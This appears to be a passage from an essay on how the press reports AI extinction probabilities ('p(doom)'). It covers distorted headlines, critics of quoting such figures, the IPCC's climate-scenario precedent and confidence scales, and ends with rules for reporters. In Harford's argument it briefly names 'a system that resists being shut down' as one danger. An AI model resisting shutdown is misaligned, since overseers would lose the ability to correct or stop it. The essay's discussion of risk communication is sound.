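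Ten days earlier, Fortune had quoted Jensen Huang as saying "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Huang gave a probability, while LeCun described how he feels. But Hong's headline omits Huang's figure, so a reader who saw only the two headlines would probably think LeCun was the one who gave a probability of zero.

The French site Developpez translated Fortune's headline as *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* ("says he has no fear"), referring to human extinction. The translator dropped the quotation marks and the zero, which happened to make the headline more accurate than the original.

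Headlines can also omit the caveat attached to a high number. 凤凰网's headline for Hinton's reply to Huang put the probability of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, but in the article Hinton says he isn't predicting anything.

### Should journalists quote p(doom) at all?

After Hubinger's post in September 2026, several commentators argued that people should stop exchanging probabilities of extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, but that no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk similarly argues that the number is backed by the speaker's reputation, not by data. She adds that averaging many such numbers doesn't help, and that talk of extinction distracts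 from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos.

Wright is more concerned that companies use the figures as part of a sales pitch. He says executives announce a precise-looking chance of catastrophe, say that superintelligence is coming anyway, and present themselves as the people who can be trusted to build it. The argument applies less well to people like Coxon, who resigned, but it is a good reason to ask what a speaker wants listeners to do about the number.

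Harford's argument against quoting p(doom) may be the best one, because it would hold even if the numbers were accurate. He recalls a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but it didn't cover whether people would do their computing on mainframes, laptops or game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 7% would still not know whether to worry about stolen models, engineered viruses or a system that resists being shut down. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about which dangers to worry about.

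*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking people for a number is useful. A person who says 80% and one who says less than 1% need different conversations, and a number makes it easy to ask "why?" The essay accepts that the reasons matter more than the figure, and doesn't recommend spreading the term. But it also shows how judging people by their number can go wrong. It assumes that employees of leading AI companies who answer below 1% probably don't know the arguments, or may be "dumb in some ways". Someone who draws that conclusion from the number is less likely to listen to the explanation. The essay has no category for people who know the arguments well and still decline to answer.

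Journalists who drop the numbers have to use words, which people interpret very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

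"Serious risk" is probably even vaguer when it refers to extinction, because some people call a risk serious when it is likely and others when the outcome would be terrible. According to 凤凰网, Hinton told *The Guardian* that nobody knows how serious the risk is, but that it is serious. Without his estimate of 10–20%, a reader couldn't tell whether he meant one in 500 or one in two.

Even the critics find it hard to avoid the figures. Shendruk's article includes a table of five people's p(doom), and Wright gives figures for four, because they needed the numbers to show how widely opinions vary. Their complaints are really about numbers reported without their origin, and journalists can fix that while still reporting the numbers. Axios did so by following Hinton's 10–20% with his remark to CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

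Marcus suggests that reporters could also distinguish between what AI researchers believe and whether those beliefs are true. He argues that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was well placed to describe his colleagues' beliefs, but much of what would determine whether they are right lies outside his expertise. A reporter can check the claim that "many people at these companies fear extinction" by asking them, but can't check "AI may kill everyone by 2030" that way.

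### What happened when climate scientists declined

Climate scientists once had a similar argument. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and deliberately didn't say which were more likely. The following year it projected that the world would warm by between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, again without saying which part of the range was most probable.

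Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether warming of 5.8°C was a real prospect or a remote one, and that they would guess if the experts wouldn't tell them. To show what was at stake, he combined the panel's scenarios with climate models in two plausible ways, which gave a 23% and a 39% chance of warming by more than 3.5°C.

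Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped create the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities made sense for natural systems that scientists could observe repeatedly. Future emissions depend on politics, technology and people's choices, which nobody can rerun. They feared that expert guesses would hide this uncertainty behind numbers that looked scientific. Their argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Schneider's own results gave it some support, since his answer nearly doubled when he changed his method.

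But Schneider was right that readers would supply their own probabilities. Within weeks, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper reported in *Science* a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. They had treated the scenarios as equally likely, which the people who wrote the scenarios had never said. Years later, many researchers and journalists described a newer scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", though its designers had meant it as a high-end case. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters were still trying to correct this in 2020. In 2021, the IPCC noted that such high emissions were now considered unlikely.

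When experts decline to give a probability, someone else usually adds one later, often by a crude rule such as equal weights or 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to invent a probability because of this, but they and anyone interviewing them have a reason to say which numbers would misrepresent their view.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's 2010 guidance for authors uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. Likelihood is a probability, so "very likely" means at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how much experts agree. Authors must not treat confidence as a probability.

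The guidance also tells authors how much to claim. When scientists understand a process poorly, authors describe only the evidence and the agreement. With better knowledge they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a probability. Most of the people in this debate would fit somewhere on that ladder:

| Person | What the person could report |
|---|---|
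| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little evidence, low agreement; restrictions probably raise the risk |
| Hinton | Well above 1%, with low confidence |
| LeCun | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust |
| Hubinger | More than 10% within ten years |

Under the guidance, authors may leave out the level of confidence only if it is high or very high. By that standard, "10%" on its own in a headline implies that the evidence is strong. But insiders, as Axios reported, may use it to mean that they are enormously uncertain. "About 10%, with very low confidence" would be a clumsy headline but much closer to what the speaker means.

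Confidence scales can also mislead, because vague statements can get high ratings. A 2010 review of the IPCC by the world's science academies found that some authors had given high confidence to statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. "AI could pose serious risks" would get very high confidence on any scale, because it could hardly be false.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence agencies handle uncertainty, also want analysts to report likelihood and confidence separately. Their standard example is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama concluded that the odds were "fifty-fifty". Most of the estimates were above 50%, so his answer probably expressed uncertainty, like many of the survey answers described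 earlier.

In a 2018 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information. The third matters most for decisions that can wait. Suppose two risks both have a 10% probability, but a year of research would probably move the first to 1% or 30% and leave the second unchanged. A government that had to make a final decision today should treat them alike. If it could safely wait, it would have a good reason to pay for research on the first before deciding. Friedman and Zeckhauser found in an experiment that each part separately affected how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision, so readers can probably handle more than a single percentage.

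This approach suits Hinton better than it suits Narayanan and Kapoor, because it calls for a likelihood however poor the evidence is, with a statement of confidence to show how poor. The IPCC lets authors leave out the likelihood, as researchers who decline on principle want to do.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. The 2026 edition gives no probability of extinction of its own. It concludes, as Axios notes, that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and it describes experts as divided about future systems. According to the 2025 edition, some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so great.

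That avoids false precision, but "implausible" and "modest" can be misread in the same ways as "serious possibility". All three groups also hold a view about how likely the event is, so an expert who thinks nobody can say would have to be left out or put in the wrong group, much as on the p(doom) lists. Adding a fourth group would be easy.

### Rules for reporters and compilers

1. Quote the person's words first. If a number is a translation of those words, say who translated it. Altman's "most likely" became "above 50%" without any such note.
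2. Report a refusal as a refusal, with the reason. Don't replace it with 0% or with the figures of the person's colleagues, as happened when Altman was grouped with Amodei and Musk.
3. Trace each number to the occasion on which the person gave it, and include the date. LeCun's "<0.01%" leads back to an article that doesn't quote him.
4. Keep the event, the deadline and any condition. Without them, Karnofsky's limits on reasonable opinion about one scenario turned into his p(doom).
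5. State who could have appeared on a list. The 12 people in *The AI Risk Spectrum* are twice as likely as surveyed researchers to be at 10% or higher.
6. Keep a quotation with its subject, in the headline as well as the article. LeCun's "zero concerns" were about security incidents.
7. Say how confident the speaker is. Hinton's 10–20% and his "wild guess" belong in the same paragraph.
8. Ask people who decline whether it would be wrong to describe them as thinking the risk is negligible. The IPCC's scenario authors left that kind of question open, and other people answered it for them.
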